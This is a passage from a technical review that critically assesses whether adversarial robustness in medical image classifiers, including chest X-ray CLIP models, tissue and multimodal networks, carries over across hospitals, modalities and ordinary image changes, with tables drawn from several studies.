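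Certified robustness at the fifth hospital agrees with the AutoAttack results. Robustness to pixel changes fell four times as much between the training hospitals and the fifth as it did on PACS, although slides of the same tissue look far more alike than photographs and sketches do. Robustness to rotation barely fell, probably because tissue looks much the same at any angle. How much robustness carries over to new data can therefore depend on the kind of change a defence is meant to withstand.

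### Chest X-ray models that match images with text

Chest X-rays allow a wider test because several institutions have published large collections with similar labels. As part of their survey, Dong and colleagues tested zero-shot robustness by training a model adversarially on one collection, MIMIC, and attacking it on three others. The test was zero-shot because the model had no training on those three collections, but the attacker had full access to their images and correct labels.

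The model was a medical version of CLIP, which consists of an image network $f$ and a text network $g$. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for an X-ray and its written report close together. To classify an image $x$, the software compares it with a short phrase $t_c$ for each possible answer $c$:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\exp\big[\cos(f(x),g(t_c))\big]}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big[\cos(f(x),g(t_{c'}))\big]}$$

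The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The phrases can be as simple as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", so the model can be used to look for diseases that nobody labelled in its training data. An attack changes the pixels so that the image's list moves towards the wrong phrase's list.

Dong and colleagues compared three ways of training against such attacks. TeCoA trains the image network to match an attacked image with its correct text. PMG-FT does the same but also limits how much the network's features can change. FARE uses no labels and trains the network to give an attacked image nearly the same features that the original model gave the clean image.

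In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include two newer methods in a test on the same three collections. One is AoS, from 2025. The other is their own, which arranges the labels in a tree, with broad categories above specific ones, and trains against attacks on every level at once. On everyday photographs, they found that models trained only to tell specific classes apart were still easy to fool about broad ones, such as whether an animal is a canine. The table gives AUC on clean images and under 20-step PGD.

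| Collection | TeCoA | PMG-FT | FARE, in the survey | FARE, in the 2026 paper | AoS | Label hierarchy (two trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.674 → 0.526 | 0.692 → 0.538 | 0.702 → 0.541 | 0.687 → 0.533 | 0.718 → 0.572 | 0.730 → 0.571 |
| CheXpert | 0.857 → 0.685 | 0.850 → 0.688 | 0.866 → 0.694 | 0.845 → 0.679 | 0.883 → 0.719 | 0.876 → 0.724 |
| PadChest | 0.602 → 0.483 | 0.619 → 0.495 | 0.627 → 0.505 | 0.615 → 0.490 | 0.643 → 0.531 | 0.639 → 0.562 |

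In the survey, Dong and colleagues conclude that zero-shot robustness "generalizes effectively to diverse biomedical databases". Their best results under attack were 0.541 on ChestX-ray14, 0.694 on CheXpert and 0.505 on PadChest, where guessing gives 0.5. Only the CheXpert result shows that useful diagnostic information survived the attack, since the defended model hardly beat guessing on the other two datasets.

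The comparison also has no undefended CLIP model, so it can't show how much of the remaining AUC the defence provided. Dong and colleagues don't report an attack on held-back MIMIC images either, so readers can't tell whether the model lost robustness on the new collections or had little to begin with.

An AUC near 0.5 under attack can still be an improvement, because an attack can push an undefended model's AUC far below 0.5. In the same survey, PGD at 1/255 reduced the AUC of an undefended ResNet-18 on ChestX-ray14 from 0.710 to 0.233. The survey's CLIP models were very probably tested at 1/255 too, because the 2026 paper reports that perturbation size for its medical tests and its TeCoA and PMG-FT figures match the survey's exactly. If an undefended medical CLIP model is about as fragile as the ResNet-18, adversarial training on MIMIC raised its AUC under attack by roughly 0.3.

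Attacks of 1/255 reduced general-purpose CLIP's average accuracy across 15 image collections from 64.9% to 7.2%, according to Dong, Zhang and colleagues. The defence therefore probably stops an attacker from reversing the model's ranking of sick and healthy patients, but on two of the three collections it leaves a ranking close to random.

Adversarial training on the target collection gave much better protection. A ResNet-18 trained adversarially on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.671 under the same attack, compared with 0.541 for the best CLIP model in the survey. The two models had similar clean AUCs, but their designs and training data differ so much that the gap of 0.13 is only a rough indication of how much protection is lost when a defended model is used on a new collection.

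PadChest has labels for 192 diseases, many of them rare, and no method reached an AUC of 0.65 on it even without an attack. A model that barely detects a disease has little accuracy to lose under attack, so a defence has little to protect.

The 2026 results are better but do not change this picture much. The best AUCs under attack rose to 0.572, 0.724 and 0.562. The largest gain was on PadChest, where a tree of labels might help because a rare disease can share a broad category with common ones, although the paper does not test this. Some of the smaller differences between methods may be noise, since the figures for FARE under attack differ between the two papers by up to 0.015, which is unexplained. Among the three older methods, FARE is the best on all three collections in the survey, but in the 2026 paper it is second on ChestX-ray14 and PadChest and last on CheXpert.

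The attack was also small. On the 15 general collections, the label-hierarchy model trained at 1/255 was 44.3% accurate under attacks of that size but 9.9% at 4/255. The X-ray models would probably also drop below 0.5 under larger attacks.

Dong and colleagues used only chest X-rays, both in MIMIC and in the three test collections, although they introduce their experiment as a test across datasets and modalities. The results are evidence about transfer between institutions, but not about transfer from X-rays to CT or MRI.

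### How undefended models vary between collections

The missing baseline matters because even undefended models can look much more robust on one dataset than on another. Ghamizi and colleagues compared seven chest X-ray models without adversarial training on three datasets covering 18 diseases. Six of the models had the same design, DenseNet-121, and differed only in their training data. Each of the 16 earlier studies in their review had used only one dataset.

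The top-1 score is how often a model's highest-ranked disease is correct, and the top-3 score is the share of the three correct labels that appear among its three highest-ranked diseases. Each cell in the table gives both scores, in per cent, under 25-step PGD at 1/255.

| Training data | Attacked on ChestX-ray14 | Attacked on CheXpert | Attacked on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8 / 21.4 | 34.4 / 43.0 | 3.3 / 13.9 |
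| CheXpert | 1.6 / 6.3 | 0.9 / 9.0 | 1.3 / 19.5 |
| PadChest | 8.3 / 34.9 | 11.8 / 22.7 | 12.1 / 53.6 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 / 27.9 | 5.7 / 40.8 | 17.5 / 49.3 |
| RSNA | 8.1 / 21.2 | 5.4 / 17.0 | 7.2 / 16.4 |
| ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.8 / 32.1 | 5.6 / 19.1 | 8.6 / 37.7 |

The model trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 13.8% on its own collection, 34.4% on CheXpert and 3.3% on PadChest. A researcher who had defended this model and tested it only on CheXpert could easily have reported that its robustness more than doubled at a new institution. The CheXpert model did worst on its own collection by top-1 score.

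Which model is most robust depends on the score used. On ChestX-ray14 images, the model trained on the same dataset was the most robust by top-1 score, and the PadChest model was by top-3 score. On PadChest images, the MIMIC model led by one score and the PadChest model by the other. Network design also matters. With the combined training data, DenseNet-121 did better than a ResNet on CheXpert images by top-1 score (5.6% to 2.6%) but worse by top-3 score (19.1% to 30.9%).

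Under Ghamizi and colleagues' other attack, which steers a model towards rare combinations of diseases, the best model again depended on the metric. In one version, the combined model had the best top-1 score, the PadChest model had the best top-3 score and AUC, and the ChestX-ray14 model's errors were the least risky. The RSNA model had the smallest squared error, but its top-1 and top-3 scores were 0%.

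The study's conclusion that mixing collections makes models less robust holds for the top-1 score on ChestX-ray14 images, where the combined model scored 4.8% and the single-collection model 13.8%. But the combined model had the higher top-3 score on those images, 32.1% against 21.4%, and it beat the CheXpert model by both scores on CheXpert images. These results are weak evidence against Alhamoud and colleagues' approach of training on data from several hospitals.

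Many of the scores are close to what a random ordering of the 18 diseases would average, which is about 5.6% for top-1 and 16.7% for top-3. Many X-rays show fewer than three diseases, so the three labels counted as correct must include absent diseases, and the formula has no medical basis for choosing one absent disease over another. Ghamizi and colleagues also don't tabulate the same scores for clean images, so some of the differences between collections may have existed before the attack.

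### Ordinary changes in the images

Most hospitals will encounter new scanners and poor exposures far more often than deliberate attacks. Adversarial training would be more attractive if it also helped with these, but in Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments it did not. On clean images from unseen domains, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones in all five datasets. They were also less accurate on domains seen in training, so their accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary networks when they moved to unseen ones. On PACS, clean accuracy fell by 14.5 points for ordinary networks and 17.5 for PGD-trained ones. On the tissue images, it fell by 3.9 points for both.

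Martínez-Martínez and colleagues looked at one specific change, contrast. They raised the contrast of X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images, and for ultrasound they also lowered it, as can happen when an operator presses the probe too hard. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent:

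$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 90% probability to a disease the patient doesn't have scores 0.81 on that image, compared with 0.36 if it gives 60%.

On X-rays and ultrasound, networks with plain adversarial training were sensitive to changes in contrast, as ordinary networks were. Networks trained on images with altered contrast handled these changes better but were easier to attack.

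Their combined method, RTDA, aims to do both. Each training step uses three versions of an image: the original $x$, a version $g(x)$ with ordinary alterations such as higher contrast, and an attacked version $x+\delta$. The loss is

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(g(x)),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term trains the network to diagnose the attacked image correctly. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average and is zero if all three agree. If the network gives a disease a probability of 90% on the original and altered images but 30% on the attacked one, the divergence is about 0.19. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the second term counts.

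On X-rays, RTDA was the only method that had a low Brier score at both contrast levels and resisted attacks well. On mammograms with raised contrast, RTDA came second to training on altered contrast alone. On ultrasound, two other methods performed better under changed contrast, but RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy under the largest attack, while one of those two fell to around 30%.

RTDA's training included the same kind of contrast changes as the test, while plain adversarial training did not. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training alone does not protect against these changes. The simulated changes don't show whether RTDA would also protect against changes nobody planned for, such as a new scanner.

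A 2024 experiment tested adversarially trained and ordinary networks on images altered in five common ways: rotation, tilt, blur, random noise and changed contrast. It used ten network designs and chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, some of which showed pneumonia. The attack was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from how the loss responds to small random changes. On rotated, tilted and blurred images, error rates rose in much the same way for both kinds of network. The adversarially trained networks did better on images with noise or changed contrast, but the ordinary networks also did fairly well on these, with error rates below 20%.

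Training on the alterations themselves worked much better. When a fifth of the training images had one kind of alteration, such as rotation, the networks' error rate hardly depended on how many test images had it, and the networks did no worse on clean images. In another test, half of the training images each had one of the five alterations, and a test image could have any combination of them. Average error was lower than with ordinary training, by 9.9 percentage points on the X-rays and 5.2 points on breast ultrasound.

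SPSA training helped with contrast changes in one study, but PGD training did not in the other. Differences in attack, image size and strength of the contrast change could each explain this. In both studies, adversarial training was no substitute for training on the change a hospital expects. The results for blur and rotation make sense because the training attacks change each pixel by at most a few grey levels, which is too little to produce a rotated or heavily blurred image.

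The 2024 experiment supports Alhamoud and colleagues' finding that visual similarity is a poor guide. On a standard similarity index, where 1 means identical, blurred images scored 0.83, noisy images 0.68 and images with changed contrast 0.63. Blur changed the images least by this measure, yet it harmed ordinary networks more than noise or contrast changes did.

Some evidence points the other way, since adversarially trained networks usually did best on the damaged images that Mouton and colleagues used. But those results are averages over many kinds of damage, some of which change individual pixels slightly, much as an attack does, so they could hide a weakness to particular kinds.

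Adding random noise to training images takes less computation than generating adversarial examples because it requires no gradients. Alhamoud and colleagues found that its benefits carry over to unseen domains. Under strong noise, training with noise raised accuracy on the unseen PACS domains from 21% to 69%. *Noise Injection* (2025) examined whether it also helps COVID-19 classifiers on chest X-rays from new sources when there are few training images. The benefit shrank as the training sources became less alike, perhaps because training on varied sources already makes a network ignore some of the same differences.

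## Carrying robustness from one kind of image to another

A short search of preprints found no study that adversarially trains a network on one medical modality and then attacks it on another. The search did not cover medical journals, so one may exist. The evidence below is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments that move robust networks between sets of photographs or from photographs to tissue images, and from systems built for several modalities at once. On photographs, a network keeps some robustness if only its last layer changes, but it can lose almost all of it if the whole network is trained further on clean images.

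### What a direct test needs

For a test from chest X-rays to CT, a researcher would:

1. Train a network adversarially on X-rays.
2. Make it usable on CT. If the labels mean the same thing in both modalities, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, the network can run unchanged. Otherwise the researcher freezes every layer except the last and refits that one on clean CT images.
3. Attack the finished network on CT images of new patients, using its own gradients.
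4. Repeat all of this, for comparison, with a network that had ordinary training on the X-rays.

The refitting has to use clean images, because training on attacked CT images would itself add robustness. A third network, adversarially trained on CT from the start, would show how much less robust the transferred network is.

A network may need refitting for a new kind of image even when the labels stay the same. X-rays and CT slices look so different that a network trained only on X-rays may do little better than guessing on CT images, even without an attack.

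Dong and colleagues transferred a defended model only between chest X-ray collections, and Curl and colleagues transferred attacked images between undefended networks. Neither of these closely related studies tested whether robustness carries over from one kind of image to another.

### Refitting only the last layer

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, ran all four steps on photographs. They treated a network as a feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$, followed by a last layer that scores each class. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the last layer's weights for two classes, and constants are left out, the network prefers class $a$ when $(w_a-w_b)\cdot z(x)$ is positive. Suppose an attack changes the features by $\Delta z$. The preference is safe if

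$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot z(x) \;>\; \lVert w_a-w_b\rVert\,\lVert \Delta z\rVert$$

Robustness can therefore carry over if the attack moves the features only slightly on the new images and the features clearly separate the new classes. A network can meet one condition without meeting the other.

The table gives their results as accuracy on clean images and then under 20-step PGD, with a budget of 5/255 for features from ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

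| Features from → new task | Ordinary features, last layer refitted | Robust features, last layer refitted | Adversarial training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.1% → 0% | 72.1% → 17.7% | 87.3% → 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 49.7% → 0% | 41.6% → 11.6% | 59.9% → 22.8% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.5% → 0% | 88.3% → 22.7% | – → 53.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.8% → 0.1% | 68.9% → 15.2% | – → 29.5% |

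After refitting on the new task without attacked images, models with robust features reached 39% to 51% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training on that task achieved, while models with ordinary features had no robust accuracy.

Even a small change of task reduced robustness. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and trained a robust network on one. After they refitted it on clean images, its accuracy under attack was 25.2% on the original classes and 15.9% on the others. They conclude that robustness transfers better between similar datasets. The change from X-ray to microscopy is larger than any they tested, so these figures may be too optimistic for medical modalities.

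They also replaced the last layer with several new ones. Adding five hidden layers to ordinary ImageNet features raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 from 0% to 6.6%. Accuracy fell back to 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss does not flatten out when the network is very confident, so the apparent robustness was gradient masking. Robust features remained robust under the same attack. A medical study that adds several layers to an existing network should therefore test robustness with more than plain PGD.

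### Fine-tuning the whole network

Medical researchers often continue training every layer of a pretrained network on their own images. This usually raises clean accuracy, but the features can lose the stability they gained from adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they retrained more and more layers of a robust CIFAR network on clean images. Robustness held while they retrained only the final layers, but fell suddenly when they included earlier ones.

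To limit the loss, they added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust network:

$$L(\text{label loss}) + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z_0(x)\rVert$$

Here $z_0(x)$ is the original network's features for the same clean image, which the researchers can calculate once and store. They updated only the last layer for the first half of training, then the rest of the network except batch normalisation. The table shows the results of moving a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10.

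| Weight of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Features frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

When the penalty was close to zero, fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness. At $\lambda = 0.005$, clean accuracy was 7 points higher than with frozen features, and robustness was about the same. A hospital that fine-tunes a robust network in the usual way may therefore end up with one that is no more robust than an ordinary network, and its clean accuracy would not show the loss.

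The alternative is to fine-tune on attacked images of the new kind. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that adversarially fine-tuning a network with robust ImageNet weights made it more robust on CIFAR than adversarial training from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues then compared adversarial fine-tuning with frozen robust features at different dataset sizes. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, frozen features did better on both clean and attacked images. With more data, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, but frozen features always had higher clean accuracy.

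The result for small datasets would matter most in medicine, where a rare disease may have only a few dozen scans. But it depends on the frozen features being useful for the new images, and features learned from photographs or X-rays may not separate the classes in an MRI task.

### From everyday photographs to tissue

The closest published tests of a large change in image type take versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs and evaluate them on PCAM, a set of small microscope images of lymph node tissue. The models had no training on PCAM. About half of the PCAM images contain tumour, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

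In their 2026 paper on label hierarchies, Dong and colleagues attacked these models with 20-step PGD at 1/255. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, for four of their 15 datasets. STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | STL-10 | EuroSAT | PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% → 1.5% | 97.2% → 38.5% | 38.3% → 0.1% | 52.3% → 0.1% |
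| TeCoA | 58.7% → 41.5% | 92.2% → 83.5% | 25.3% → 16.6% | 47.2% → 26.8% |
| PMG-FT | 60.2% → 38.9% | 93.9% → 84.0% | 24.3% → 14.9% | 48.5% → 26.1% |
| FARE | 57.9% → 29.8% | 94.8% → 84.4% | 24.8% → 10.2% | 44.9% → 22.5% |
| AoS | 60.6% → 47.3% | 96.8% → 86.1% | 29.3% → 17.3% | 50.2% → 36.2% |
| Label hierarchy (five trees) | 61.9% → 49.1% | 97.2% → 88.2% | 30.9% → 18.9% | 51.7% → 37.8% |

On PCAM, accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to as much as 37.8%. Between 50% and 73% of the correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 51% to 79% on ImageNet. The models' answers therefore became more stable on tissue images too, even though the adversarial fine-tuning used only photographs.

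But even on clean PCAM images, the models did no better than guessing. The original CLIP scored 52.3%, and none of the fine-tuned models scored higher. A program that called every image healthy would score about 50% under any attack, well above the best of these models. The features may have been stable enough, but combined with CLIP's phrases they did not separate tumour from healthy tissue.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports a similar test with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images from each dataset. The paper's own method, QT-AFT, trains on attacked photographs paired with detailed captions instead of class names. A second AI model wrote the captions.

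| CLIP size | Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | TeCoA | 63.3% → 32.8% | 57.9% → 20.5% |
| | PMG-FT | 55.6% → 30.1% | 48.0% → 47.7% |
| | FARE | 50.6% → 20.0% | 48.0% → 48.0% |
| | QT-AFT | 51.9% → 19.6% | 51.1% → 44.1% |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | TeCoA | 69.3% → 42.0% | 48.0% → 47.2% |
| | FARE | 64.4% → 33.2% | 48.0% → 48.0% |
| | QT-AFT | 65.9% → 32.3% | 60.7% → 28.4% |

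Some of these models look almost perfectly robust on PCAM, probably because they gave nearly every image the same answer. Four of the seven scored exactly 48.0% on clean images, which would happen if they always chose the same label and 48% of the sample had that label.

Only two models, TeCoA at 57.9% and the larger QT-AFT at 60.7%, were clearly more accurate than guessing on clean tissue images. These two had the lowest accuracies under attack, so ranking the models by robust accuracy on PCAM would put the least useful ones first.

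Results with altered training captions show how little the PCAM scores mean. Waseda and colleagues removed the nouns, removed the adjectives and adverbs, shuffled the words or used a weaker captioning model. Across these versions, clean accuracy on PCAM stayed between 49% and 52%, but accuracy under attack ranged from 29.1% to 49.3%. Captions of everyday photographs seem unlikely to change a model's ability to recognise tumours, but they could easily change how strongly it is biased towards one of the two answers.

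Refitting the last layer on clean PCAM images would make a fairer test, because the network could then use any information about tissue in its features. The ordinary version of CLIP would need the same refitting. The current ImageNet-to-PCAM results show that some stability carries over to tissue images, but they don't show that the network can make useful, robust diagnoses.

### Does broader training help?

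ImageNet may be too narrow a source of robustness that carries over to other kinds of images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that light adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP overfit to ImageNet. It tests training CLIP adversarially from the pretraining stage instead, on large and varied data. On photographs of cars, the resulting model had almost seven times the robust accuracy of the next best one.

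Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, kept the fine-tuning that takes less compute but replaced ImageNet with a million images and captions from the web. Average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 on 14 other datasets was 37.7%, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA and 33.9% for PMG-FT. But on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, it was 11.5%, slightly below TeCoA's 13.1%. Satellite images are among the least photograph-like in their test, so the web data may help less with unusual kinds of image. Neither study reported results on medical images.

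Robustness can fall sharply even from one set of photographs to another. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-FT, fine-tuned on ImageNet, on other image sets that share its classes. Accuracy under PGD fell from 39.4% on ImageNet to 9.6% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unfamiliar positions and settings, and clean accuracy fell from 61.7% to 21.5%. But on sketches, the model kept 68% of its clean accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 64% it kept on ImageNet. How different two sets of images look is again a poor guide to how much robustness carries over.

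### Making scans look more like photographs

Another approach changes the images to suit the network. Chen and Luo (2024), in *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, argue that medical models are fragile partly because they start from networks trained on photographs, which have different textures and colours. They put two small trainable modules in front of such a network:

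1. The texture module compresses a grey scan and rebuilds it as a new grey image.
2. The colour module turns that image into three colour channels.
3. The pretrained network and a new classifier diagnose the result.

All the parts train together on clean images. Despite the method's aim, it involves no adversarial training.

Colouring a scan can destroy details that matter for diagnosis, so Chen and Luo added a loss that preserves texture. It uses the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which records how often a pixel of brightness $i$ lies at a fixed distance and direction from a pixel of brightness $j$. If $P(i,j)$ is that frequency, one summary of it is

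$$\text{contrast}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2P(i,j)$$

which is low for smooth images and high for images with sharp local changes. They compared five such summaries in eight directions before and after colouring. The texture loss had a weight of 0.02 and the ordinary classification loss 0.98.

The method was tested with three pretrained networks on two-class tasks in four modalities. The table lists clean accuracy before and after adding the modules and the texture loss.

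| Images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 97.9% → 96.9% | 97.5% → 97.3% | 98.1% → 97.3% |
| Chest CT | 97.5% → 95.6% | 97.5% → 96.9% | 98.8% → 98.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 92.2% → 91.8% | 92.0% → 91.8% | 92.6% → 92.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.6% → 71.4% | 79.4% → 77.8% | 73.0% → 68.3% |

Ultrasound seems to have lost the most accuracy, but all its accuracies are multiples of 1/63. Its test set therefore probably had 63 images, and the losses amount to one to three more misclassified images.

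The attack results are less complete. For one modality, which Chen and Luo do not name, the ordinary network scored below 20% under PGD at 1/255 and the adapted network scored about 80%. With momentum added to the attack, the adapted network scored about 60%. At 3/255 it scored about 40% under two of the attacks, which is less than always giving the same answer would score on these balanced classes. The method did not help on ultrasound. Chen and Luo attribute this to the more complex texture of ultrasound images, though the ultrasound dataset was also by far the smallest, with 420 images.

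The gain at 1/255 may partly reflect gradient masking. The texture module shrinks the image and rebuilds it, which could remove small perturbations or make useful gradients harder to find. The 20-point gap between two similar attacks suggests that at least one of them was much weaker than the strongest possible attack. Testing with AutoAttack or a black-box attack would help show whether gradient masking occurred.

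Chen and Luo also applied their colour module, trained on breast ultrasound, to chest CT and brain MRI. They suggest that the result shows effective transfer, but they show only coloured pictures and give no diagnostic accuracy for the transferred module, with or without an attack. The experiment therefore does not show that robustness transferred from ultrasound to CT or MRI.

### One defended system for several modalities

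A single network could also learn several modalities together. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) proposes MAIL, a network with a separate branch for each modality and attention layers that combine information from the branches. A second version, Robust-MAIL, adds defenses against adversarial attacks.

Its defence combines adversarial training with randomness. Some of the network's filters contain random numbers instead of learned weights, and the attention layers add noise whose strength the network learns. In each training step, the algorithm draws random filters, uses PGD to attack the network, draws new filters and trains on the attacked images. Testing also uses one set of random filters for the attack and another for the diagnosis.

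| Images | Undefended MAIL, clean | Robust-MAIL, PGD at 4/255 | Best other defence, PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 99.4% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Chest X-ray (tuberculosis) | 99.3% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| Mammogram | 96.1% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Colon tissue | 93.7% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 97.1% | 44.2% | 42.3% |
| Blood cells (leukaemia) | 97.1% | 84.4% | 82.3% |

Dhar and colleagues built the other defences into the same network, so the comparison is reasonable. Robust-MAIL led by 2 to 5 points. Results differed much more between datasets, but those differences do not line up with modality. Colon tissue and blood cell images are both microscopy, yet their results differ by 39 points, probably in part because the colon task has nine classes and the leukaemia task has two. About two thirds of the images in the skin set show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would score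 roughly as well as Robust-MAIL did under attack.

The attacks may also have been too weak. Because the filters change between the attack and the diagnosis, a perturbation made for one set of filters may not work against the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked this kind of defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws, but Dhar and colleagues do not mention doing this. Their step size was 10/255, two and a half times the perturbation budget, so each step pushes pixels to the edge of their permitted range. They ran AutoAttack only on a different network, then tested Robust-MAIL on the resulting images, where it scored 2 to 16 points higher than under PGD.

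They removed the random parts to measure their contribution. Without any of them, accuracy under PGD was 0% on skin images and 2.6% on chest X-rays. With only attention noise, accuracy was 48.3% and 73.4%. An adversarially trained network would not normally fall to 0%, so the version without random parts probably had no adversarial training either. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the protection came from adversarial training.

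Dhar and colleagues tested Robust-MAIL on datasets it had been trained on. Their results suggest that one design can work in several modalities, which is closer to transferring a recipe than a trained model. To test whether a trained model transfers, they would have to leave one modality out of the adversarial training and then attack the network on it.

### Ordinary damage in five modalities

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, also built one model for several modalities, RobustMedCLIP. Despite the name, they did not train it adversarially, and they tested it on ordinary image damage rather than attacks. The damage was two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, pixelation, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five levels.

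They started with BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text, and fine-tuned a small set of added weights in its image network. The training data were clean images from five modalities, at most 10% of each training set. They measured errors relative to the original CLIP:

$$\text{corruption error}=100\times\frac{\text{model's total error over the five levels}}{\text{CLIP's total error over the five levels}}$$

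The table gives the average over all seven kinds of damage. Lower is better, and CLIP scores 100. MediMeta-C, like MedMNIST-C, is a collection of damaged images.

| Images | MediMeta-C: BioMedCLIP → RobustMedCLIP | MedMNIST-C: BioMedCLIP → RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 112.4 → 70.1 | 90.0 → 50.7 |
| Breast | 88.9 → 68.2 | 67.6 → 78.7 |
| Chest X-ray | 98.4 → 78.0 | 114.7 → 61.0 |
| Fundus | 372.3 → 134.1 | 122.3 → 133.7 |
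| OCT | 103.7 → 69.0 | 98.4 → 67.1 |

Fine-tuning helped on blood cells, X-rays and OCT in both collections. On fundus images, RobustMedCLIP made about a third more errors than the original CLIP in both, which contradicts Imam and colleagues' description of it as superior on these images. The breast results differ between the collections, one of which uses mammograms and the other ultrasound.

Much of the improvement comes from better accuracy on clean images rather than greater resistance to damage. On the MediMeta blood cells, RobustMedCLIP made 24% as many errors as CLIP on clean images and 70% as many on damaged ones, so it lost most of its advantage. The comparison also favours RobustMedCLIP because CLIP was not trained on these datasets.

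Imam and colleagues argue that the variety of modalities matters more than the amount of data. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1% to 10%, but always fine-tuned RobustMedCLIP on all five modalities. Fine-tuning it on four and testing it on the fifth would show whether any of the benefit carries over to an unseen modality.
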